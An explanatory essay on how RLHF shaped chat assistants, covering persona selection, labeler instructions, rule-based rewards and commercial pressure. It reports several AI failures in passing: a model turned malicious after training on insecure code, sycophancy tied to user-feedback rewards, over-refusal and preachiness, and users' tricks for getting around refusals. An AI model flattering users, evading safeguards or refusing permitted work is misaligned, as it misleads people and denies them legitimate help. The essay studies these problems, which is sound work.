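People's descriptions of real chatbots entered the training data of later models and added detail to the assistant character. The LessWrong post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* gives an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude 4. An early version of the model sometimes produced text resembling published transcripts from a research paper about an earlier Claude model.

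In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credited the idea to nostalgebraist and others and turned it into a theory with testable consequences. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training (all later training) refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, each training example should act as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

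Some odd experimental results fit this well. Betley and colleagues trained a model to slip security flaws into code, and it began saying that it wanted to harm people. A person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training examples are evidence that the assistant is malicious. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it was then ordinary obedience. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

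Models' internal activity provides more direct evidence about selection. Lu and colleagues found a direction in this activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. Pushing activity the opposite way seemed to make the models stop identifying as AIs. The same direction exists in the matching base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. This suggests that the Assistant developed from these older characters, though base models from 2024 or 2025 were presumably also trained on many real assistants' replies.

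### How much can later training add?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, commenting as evhub on nostalgebraist's essay *the void*, agreed with most of it but thought it underestimated post-training. He imagined a model with just two possible characters, one good and one bad. Published writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, but he argued that post-training exerts so much more pressure that it would determine which one appears. Another commenter replied that many different characters, including deceptive ones, could behave well throughout training, and that pretraining might determine which of those appears.

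The formula for penalized training shows how both could be right. If each character counts as a single option, training multiplies the odds of the good one against the bad one by $e^{(r_g - r_b)/\beta}$, where $r_g$ and $r_b$ are their average rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a one-point advantage for the good character, that factor is about 22,000, so a fourfold shift in the original odds hardly matters. If the two behave identically in every training conversation, they earn the same reward, so the factor is 1 and the original odds do not change. Which view applies then depends on how often training puts the characters in situations where they would act differently.

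A more basic objection, which Marks and colleagues concede, is that reinforcement learning can create behavior that no character in the training text had. Networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, and Donoway and colleagues found that small language models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. More post-training gives more room for such learning. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find the theory less useful over that period, but they are unsure how complete it is. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas "seem increasingly incoherent", but labeled these observations as subjective.

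Some of the evidence collected by Marks and colleagues already rules out the idea that a trained assistant is just a base model continuing a transcript. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the base model usually gave the two results about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Studies of internal activity have also found features specific to trained models, including some for refusal. In a study by Minder and colleagues, these features made up less than 1% of the total, but they could still greatly affect how an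 assistant behaves.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, shows how hard it is to trace a trait to one stage of training. One commenter on *the void* blamed reinforcement learning. A reply cited several studies in which base models were already sycophantic and further training made little difference. A third commenter thought that training for users' approval had since made the problem worse, and that comparisons with base models trained on text from after late 2023 were confusing. Such a model may have picked up the trait from the published answers of older assistants that learned it through reinforcement learning.

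### Comparisons without a conversation

If the role has a separate origin, a base model trained only on comparisons, without dialogue data or a prompt, shouldn't become an assistant. Bai and colleagues came close to the opposite view, believing that the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it and applying reinforcement learning. They regarded context distillation as little more than a prompt, but they started every policy from the distilled assistant, so they didn't test whether distillation was necessary.

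Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because they thought such models would be very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or stop at the end of a reply. *preface to simulacra and simulators* claims more generally that a prompt must first produce an assistant character for reinforcement learning to work on. The card game experiments by Chu and colleagues offer some indirect support for this claim, since reinforcement learning failed in them until supervised fine-tuning had taught the model a usable format.

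Comparisons could probably still teach a model to answer single questions. Suppose a base model gives a direct, helpful answer to a bare request 1% of the time. About one pair of samples in 50 would contain such an answer, which is enough for labelers to notice and reward it. If these answers scored five points higher than every other response, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ would give them about 60% of the time. That would make the model good at following instructions, much as the earlier comparisons made GPT-2 good at summaries.

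Multi-turn behavior is harder to get this way. To judge whether a model admits a mistake when a user corrects it, labelers need a text that contains the mistake and the correction. That text is already a conversation, so comparisons of its next line are dialogue data. The strict version of the experiment would therefore leave out the situations that distinguish an assistant from a model that only answers questions.

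Even after very heavy training, the assistant role remains partly tied to the dialogue format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it continued the text as part of a programming file. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also without those markers, it always changed the subject. Refusal had spread beyond the dialogue format, but helpfulness had not, at least in the cat example.

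The test is harder to run on recent base models. Their training data includes many conversations with ChatGPT and its competitors, so a bare question may be enough to make them reply like an assistant. A clean experiment would need a base model trained only on text from before 2021, and labelers who compared its continuations without ever showing it a second turn.

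## Instructions to labelers and the rise of written rules

Researchers call a labeler's choice between two outputs a preference, but the word covers at least three different judgments. Suppose a labeler compares two answers to a request for five ideas about regaining enthusiasm for a career. They might pick the answer they like better, perhaps because it is funny. They might pick the one they think the user wanted. Or they might check both answers against a written standard, such as a rule against rambling, and pick the one that meets it better.

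If labelers choose the responses they like, a reward model trained on their choices predicts their taste. If they choose what they think users would want, it predicts those guesses. If they follow a written standard, it predicts how they apply it. The recorded choices look the same in all three cases, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats them the same way. The claim that alignment methods work because they learn human preferences therefore depends on what researchers told the labelers to do.

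### "Better things happen"

Christiano and colleagues write that in 2017 their contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, but the full instructions in the paper's appendix are longer. Contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and a guide defined "better" for each robot and game. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, it meant that the robot's center moved to the right, and if the two clips were about equal, the one with the higher center was better. In Pong, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past your own. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

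The researchers already had a reward formula for each of these tasks. They did not ask labelers what they liked, but gave them a guide that put much of the formula into plain English. The guide also covered a version of Enduro in which good driving meant staying level with the other cars instead of passing them, so the same clip could be good or bad depending on the instructions. Only the novel behaviors, such as the backflip, had no reward formula, and the researchers gave the feedback on those themselves.

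The results for Ant, a robot with several legs, show how much a short instruction to labelers could matter. The guide put standing upright ahead of moving to the right, and human feedback then did significantly better than simulated feedback based on the true reward. The researchers thought this was because the instruction had shaped the reward, giving the robot credit for something useful on the way to the goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Part of the advantage of human feedback therefore came from a hint the researchers had written.

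### The summaries that copied

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave the labeling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 sample comparisons that they had labeled themselves. The instructions for summaries were brief and did not mention copying. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as one that included information not in the text.

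The model trained on 60,000 of these labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before training on comparisons, so the reward model may have learned little more than to reward copying.

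The researchers offered two explanations. The simpler one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied, labelers rewarded the copied summaries for their accuracy, and training reinforced the copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only supported statements. The counts were 8 and 19 for a model that was fine-tuned on human-written summaries and paraphrased more.

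But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Even the first three sentences of a Reddit post beat the human-written summary 97% of the time. The other explanation, that labelers mainly checked for copying because it was quick, does explain it. Because labels arrived continuously during training, the researchers didn't notice and correct the habit.

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that their own labelers, whom they had trained much more closely than the 2019 labelers, also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. The researchers checked by hand and generally agreed. The reference summaries for news were apparently not very good, so some of the 2019 labelers' choices may have been sound. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly with the new labelers. The two projects filtered the posts differently,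 so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the preference for copied Reddit summaries changed when researchers selected and trained labelers differently.

### Teaching labelers to agree

Stiennon and colleagues openly used their own standard. They defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and said they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

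The researchers wrote the instructions only after comparing many summaries and discussing their disagreements. During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not stay. The rest could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes talk through disagreements on video calls.

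The instructions listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with more weight on those near the top. The researchers gave no exact rule for trading one quality against another, and told labelers they would learn this through practice and feedback. The written standard was therefore incomplete, and labelers were taught the rest by example.

Agreement rose, but the raw percentages exaggerate the improvement. In 2019 labelers chose among four texts, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. In 2020 they chose between two, so guessing would give 50%. A simple correction is

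$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement by guessing}}{1 - \text{agreement by guessing}}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Pair of people | Agreement | By guessing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, 2019 | Author and labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Author and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
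| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two authors | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Written instructions, 2022 | Two labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |

The figures for authors and labelers in 2019 are uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues give 38% for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries in their main text, but their appendix assigns those numbers to pairs of labelers and gives the ones in the table for an author and a labeler. Either way, the corrected value lies between 0.17 and 0.28, so the close training of 2020 made a large difference. (The 77% comes from one subset of the comparisons. For the data that trained the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73%, or 0.46 after correction.)

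The researchers hardly agreed more with one another in 2020 than in 2019, but the labelers now agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher would. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion should not have made so much difference if they had been reporting fixed preferences, so they were working out what the standard required.

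### What a customer assistant should say

InstructGPT's labelers faced a much wider range of requests, some of them offensive or dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies, aiming for at least 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7. The selection therefore favored people who already judged outputs much as the researchers did. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

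Ouyang and colleagues now asked labelers to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and to skip prompts that were very unclear. The published instructions, which come from the final evaluations, count it as helpful to answer the question a person "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". But labelers saw only the prompt, not the person or the product in which the answer would appear. The researchers acknowledge that a labeler's guess might differ from what the user intended.

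The same instructions also set a standard that didn't depend on the user. They told labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained how to settle conflicts. Labelers should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They should choose the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not for a high-stakes purpose such as therapy or legal advice. For borderline cases, labelers were to ask which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This question combines all three kinds of judgment, because labelers give their own preference while imagining being the user, and the wording already specifies what sort of speaker is answering.

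During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers had postponed the difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned a different ranking of values from the one used to grade the finished model. InstructGPT still won easily. One likely reason is that the two rankings seldom conflicted, since only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content. When they did conflict, InstructGPT's behavior reflected the training priority. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

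Early in the project, labelers also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this rating because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or was "inappropriate for customer assistant". The last of these made harm depend partly on what suits a particular commercial role.

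At least one of InstructGPT's bad habits, excessive hedging, probably came from the instructions to labelers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility".

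Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to labelers' preferences, as influenced by the instructions, by the setting of a paid job and by who was giving the instructions. To test whether the reward model had learned only individual tastes, they divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The reward model had learned something the labelers shared, but they had all passed the same screening and used the same chat room, so the test can't show whether it was a taste people have in common or a standard particular to this group.

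### How stable are the answers?

Some of a labeler's answers may not express a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts its argument from survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to answer despite having no opinion. Other people have real considerations in mind but form a judgment on the spot, so the wording or order of the questions can change it.

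Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when answers differ clearly in quality, such as when one is correct and the other is wrong. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. In two existing datasets of human feedback, they looked for annotators whose ratings were highly inconsistent. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise should have pushed ratings up about as often as down, but the inconsistency pushed them mostly in one direction.

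This shows that the choice of whose ratings to keep can change what a model learns to treat as harmful, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labelers who agreed less with the researchers, their reward model did not improve. Their task was summarization, though, where even a careless labeler probably had some view about which summary was better.

Consistency is also a weak test of whether an answer is a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent while measuring different things. An annotator who applies a clear written rule will also be consistent, whatever they personally like.

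Every reward-learning algorithm assumes some formula for how people choose, and researchers usually try to find one that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose according to the formula.

The 2017 formula assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. They may instead judge regret, which is how many points a clip's decisions lose compared with the best possible ones. In the experiments, people watched a delivery vehicle that lost a point for every move, gained one for every coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that collect two coins, and another shows three moves straight toward it. The first adds up to −1 and the second to −3, so the 2017 formula predicts that 88% of people prefer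 the first. But the first clip leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination than the second, which makes it four points worse overall after counting the two coins. A formula based on regret therefore predicts that 98% prefer the second clip.

The researchers taught everyone the point values, then tried to influence how people used them:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices move toward the formula? |
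|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both |
| Taught people to calculate one of them | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes for total reward; no for regret |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly; significant only for total reward |

In the last of these experiments, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people toward adding up rewards, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers tested the decision-making question again and a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither moved people significantly in the intended direction, and the new one significantly moved them toward regret instead. Better conformity usually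 helped a computer recover the true point values. The exception was the group that learned to add up rewards and was tested in the same game. Its choices produced worse reward functions than the control group's.

The groups were small and the games were simple, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the formulas mostly disappears when a language model gives a single answer. Still, without any intervention, people's choices were closer to regret than to the total of the rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had told contractors to pick the clip in which better things happened and to consider only events they actually saw, which is close to asking about immediate outcomes. These instructions probably made the contractors' answers fit the total-reward formula better, although Christiano and colleagues didn't describe them that way.

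### Rules enter the reward

Until 2022, OpenAI wrote its standards in a guide for labelers and trained the reward model only on their choices. DeepMind's Sparrow gave its reward model the text of the rules as input. Glaese and colleagues divided good dialogue into 23 short rules, such as one against threatening statements and one against claiming to have feelings or opinions. They based the rules on published research on the harms of language models, rather than on what people liked, and consulted a legal expert for the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. They then looked for cases in which the model broke the rules.

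Raters for DeepMind's Sparrow did two jobs. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then marked whether it had. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data. The rule model took a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule.

This arrangement revealed a conflict between preferences and rules. Training Sparrow only on preferences made people choose its replies much more often, but the model also broke the rules more often. The researchers suspected that many raters who judged preferences had never done the rule task and so may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Training on both rewards gave better results, and people who tried to make Sparrow break a given rule succeeded only 8% of the time.

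The rules were not absolute, however. In its best version, Sparrow wrote eight possible replies and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{\bar{p}}} \times \left(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{p}$ is an average preference score and each $q$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the $n$ rules. Suppose a reply has average appeal and certainly follows all 23 rules. It scores 0.50. Another reply is one point more appealing but is 99% certain to break one rule. The first factor is 0.73 and the second is 0.82, so it scores 0.60 and wins. Under this formula, a broken rule is a cost that enough popularity can outweigh.

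### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke bad behavior, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. It typically complies. The researchers then ask the same model to critique its answer against a principle and rewrite it. The new answer might explain that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and could be illegal. The model critiques and rewrites its answer four times for each request, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then train a pretrained model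 to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each request. Another model reads both answers and a principle, such as choosing the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it gives to the two answers become the label. This label fits into the same loss that Christiano and colleagues used, with values such as 0.8 and 0.2 in place of the 1 and 0 used for a human choice. The researchers trained one reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

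Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. It also rarely gave evasive replies. Anthropic's previous assistant had often answered sensitive questions with little more than "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues traced this to their own instructions, which had asked workers to judge only harm, and refusing to answer is harmless. For the new tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

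The scores of the older kinds of model also changed under the new instruction. An assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless had previously seemed far less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but now the gap was much smaller. The researchers suspected that the instruction was the cause, but they couldn't be sure because they had also switched to workers from a different company.

The change also makes the comparison between rules and human labels less fair than it looks. The assistant trained on human labels learned from workers who had rewarded evasive answers, and was then judged by workers who penalized them. Anthropic had designed its constitutional method partly to eliminate such answers. The experiment shows that a model applying written principles can replace tens of thousands of human judgments about harm, but not that it would beat the same number of new human judgments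 made under the better instructions.

Bai and colleagues valued the method partly because anyone can read its 16 principles, whereas no one can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels. They also argued that developers always choose some principles, even if these stay hidden. The history of labeler instructions supports this argument. InstructGPT's labelers also worked under a detailed standard, but it reached the model only through their rankings.

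### From labelers' guides to public documents

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is the most direct example of the move from private guide to public standard. It describes how OpenAI's models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when a developer and a user disagree. OpenAI based parts of it on documentation it had already used for RLHF, and intended it as a guide for researchers and labelers. The company also said it was working on ways for models to learn directly from the document.

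Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described that December, was one such way. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model, also given the policy, selects the good examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes a model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. (Anthropic's context distillation had used the same technique in 2021 with 14 sample conversations.) In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge model with access to the policy supplies a reward. The method does not require people to write or compare answers.

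Unlike the 16 short principles of 2022, Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains the company's reasons and asks Claude to use judgment, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions. Claude models use it to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses.

Rubric-based rewards apply the same idea to individual requests. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt, and a judge model checks each of them. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, a simple version of the reward is

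$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the career question might give 3 points for offering exactly five ideas, 2 for ideas someone could try this week, and 1 for not assuming the person should quit. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria would score 4 out of 6, or about 0.67. A program could check the number of ideas, which makes that criterion a verifiable reward, but deciding whether an idea is practical still requires judgment.

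In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to choose consistently among four summaries that each had a different fault, and suggested asking labelers to describe the problems instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is worse may still agree that both problems are real.

### Are written rules still preference learning?

These methods can look like specification by rules, with preference learning remaining only as a training technique. On this view, researchers discover preferences by asking people but decide the rules themselves. When OpenAI changes a policy or Anthropic changes a principle, the training target changes even though nobody's preferences have. Sparrow's results support the distinction, since the replies people preferred often differed from those that followed the rules. The same argument applies to the 2017 work, in which contractors who marked whether Hopper had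 moved to the right were applying a specification, and the reward model learned to predict how they applied it.

Written rules still take judgment to apply. A training program can't use words like "harmful" and "wise" until a person or a model decides which of two answers fits them better. Glaese and colleagues found that raters disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, even though each rater considered only one short rule at a time. Some raters lacked the knowledge to decide, and some rules were ambiguous. Replacing the rater with a language model shifts this judgment to the model, which learned what "polite" means from human writing and, in some of Anthropic's experiments, from human comparisons as well.

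Human judgment remains necessary, but this doesn't mean that training learns human preferences in the sense of what people like or want. A judge who interprets a law also uses discretion, without voting on what the law should be. For harmlessness in particular, "learned from human judgments under instructions" has been a more accurate description than "learned from human preferences" since at least 2022. Training for helpfulness is closer to learning preferences. Anthropic still used human comparisons for it, and user approval later became a source of training data in its own right.

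People's likes and dislikes also shape the rules. When Bai and colleagues trained an assistant for too long using their constitution, it became preachy and told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers disliked this and rewrote some of the principles to discourage it. In 2019, one more line in the instructions could have told labelers to mark down copied summaries, but only after someone had read the summaries, noticed the copying and decided it was bad.

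## Customers, users and commercial pressure

The robots and Atari-playing agents of 2017 had no customers. Starting with InstructGPT, OpenAI also sold the models it was training, and its commercial needs began to affect how it trained them. This section uses "product pressure" to mean a commercial need that changes what a model learns. Selling a finished model, even to many users, doesn't count by itself because it leaves the training unchanged.

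Commercial pressure can affect training at several points. Customers' requests can become training prompts, and their reactions can become part of the reward. The criteria for labelers can describe what suits a product, as "inappropriate for customer assistant" did. A company's decision about when to release a model also determines when training stops and who will supply data for the next version.

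### Whose requests InstructGPT learned from

The idea for InstructGPT came from a product, OpenAI's GPT-3 API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Long Ouyang recalls that OpenAI's alignment team had already tried preference learning on narrower tasks. Some of the team thought of applying it to GPT-3 right after the company began selling access to the API. Ryan Lowe adds that Christiano, who then managed the team, wrote the original proposal.

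Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers typed requests to OpenAI's models. They used no data from customers' finished products. OpenAI repeatedly notified Playground users that it might train on what they typed, and no user could contribute more than 200 prompts.

These customers were already using an early InstructGPT that had learned only from demonstrations. People had seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI first had labelers write some. The labelers based part of these on uses that applicants had described when joining the API waiting list. Later prompts came from people who had seen what an instruction-following model could do.

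The mix of customer prompts determined what InstructGPT's reward model could learn. Of the customer prompts used to train it, 45.6% asked for generation, such as writing a story, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming, and only 8.4% were chat. Following instructions therefore mostly meant writing a piece of text on request, which a model could do well without asking a question back or admitting an earlier mistake.

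Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that using prompts meant for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in the comparison, so they repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This mostly resolves the concern about how the prompts were phrased, but every prompt still came from OpenAI's customers.

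People now ask chat assistants for different things. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data in which advice has overtaken writing, which now makes up 21.4% of consumer requests. The share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The categories differ from InstructGPT's, but the 2022 mix would have given a reward model far fewer examples of people asking whether to leave a marriage than of people asking for a story.

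### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

Commercial priorities held the chat assistant back at first. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it grew out of WebGPT, a project that answered questions using a web browser. Conversation seemed a natural format for this, because people ask follow-up questions and some questions need clarifying. His team built a chat assistant on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022.

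But OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was instruction following, because those were the models it was selling. When GPT-4 finished training that August, the company first fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The results excited everyone, and Schulman says people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team kept working on chat and eventually combined the chat and instruction data.

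Schulman also thought chat was easier to label. In his view, completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" was a poorly defined task that confused both the model and the labelers, whereas people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. He says the chat models had a more coherent personality and a better sense of their own limits as a result. If he is right, choosing chat as the product improved the training data before the public had used the product.

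OpenAI employees disagreed about whether the model was good enough to release. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. According to techyes (2024), some colleagues wanted to wait for a more polished model, and GPT-4 was already in development.

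The team had several reasons to go ahead. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, says on the podcast that the team was "adamant to get feedback and data as quickly as we could", and that the approaching holidays served as a deadline. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Schulman says that beta testers had liked earlier versions. His biggest worry was the model's habit of making things up. But InstructGPT was already public, and limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer, so the team decided it was ready. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, says the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk.

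OpenAI said it also launched ChatGPT to get feedback. It asked users to report bad outputs through the interface and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for good reports. Within weeks, staff were collecting users' tricks for getting around refusals and adding them to the training data for later versions.

Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the service reached a million users within five days.

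The people who built ChatGPT could not fully explain its popularity. Asked what had made it spread, Leike said, "We don't know." He told Heaven that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year, and that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable. Schulman agreed that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference.

His colleagues emphasized different changes. Liam Fedus said the conversational data had made a big difference. Lowe thought the model had taken off only once people could use it for free and in the form of an assistant. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a16z that the API and ChatGPT offered "fundamentally the same technology", and that reinforcement learning from human feedback was perhaps a small difference.

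These accounts can't settle why ChatGPT succeeded when it did, because OpenAI changed the data, the interface and the price together. They do weaken part of the standard story, because if similar models had been available for most of a year without attracting the public, progress in training alone doesn't explain the timing. But Leike's point is about the underlying models. Nobody outside OpenAI had the chat-trained version, and Schulman thought outsiders could have come "decently close" only with several rounds of fine-tuning, assuming they could fine-tune GPT-3.5.

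One of ChatGPT's best-known phrases, "As a language model trained by OpenAI", came from the raters. Leike said no one had deliberately put it in, but raters ranked replies containing it highly. Agarwal explained that raters had a list of criteria such as truthfulness, but also began to reward what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be a person. OpenAI's launch announcement listed overuse of the phrase among the model's faults. It also said the model was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

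### Users as judges

ChatGPT's users can click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, and they know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what the person behind a prompt wanted. With hundreds of millions of weekly users, OpenAI could collect a great deal of feedback even if very few people clicked, although Jaques and colleagues had argued in 2019 that asking people to press buttons doesn't scale.

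Chen says on the podcast that when a user clicks thumbs up, OpenAI trains the model to respond in ways that would bring more thumbs up. OpenAI also showed users pairs of answers and asked which they preferred. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT displayed such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". It used the same kind of judgment as the 2017 paper, but customers now made the judgments, without a written guide.

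The Journal reported that GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, owed much of its popularity to this training. Early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates because users liked the model, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

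OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with one of these updates. The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains ChatGPT against several reward signals at once. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. A simple way to combine two signals is

$$R = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{user}}$$

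where $w$ is the weight on user feedback. Suppose a person describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 2 on the main signal and 0 with users, while a flattering one scores 1 and 3. With $w = 0.1$, the candid reply wins by 1.8 to 1.2. With $w = 0.4$, the flattering reply wins by the same margin. The balance tips at $w = 0.25$, although nobody's opinion of either reply has changed. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

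### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought these ratings had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

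The model went through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
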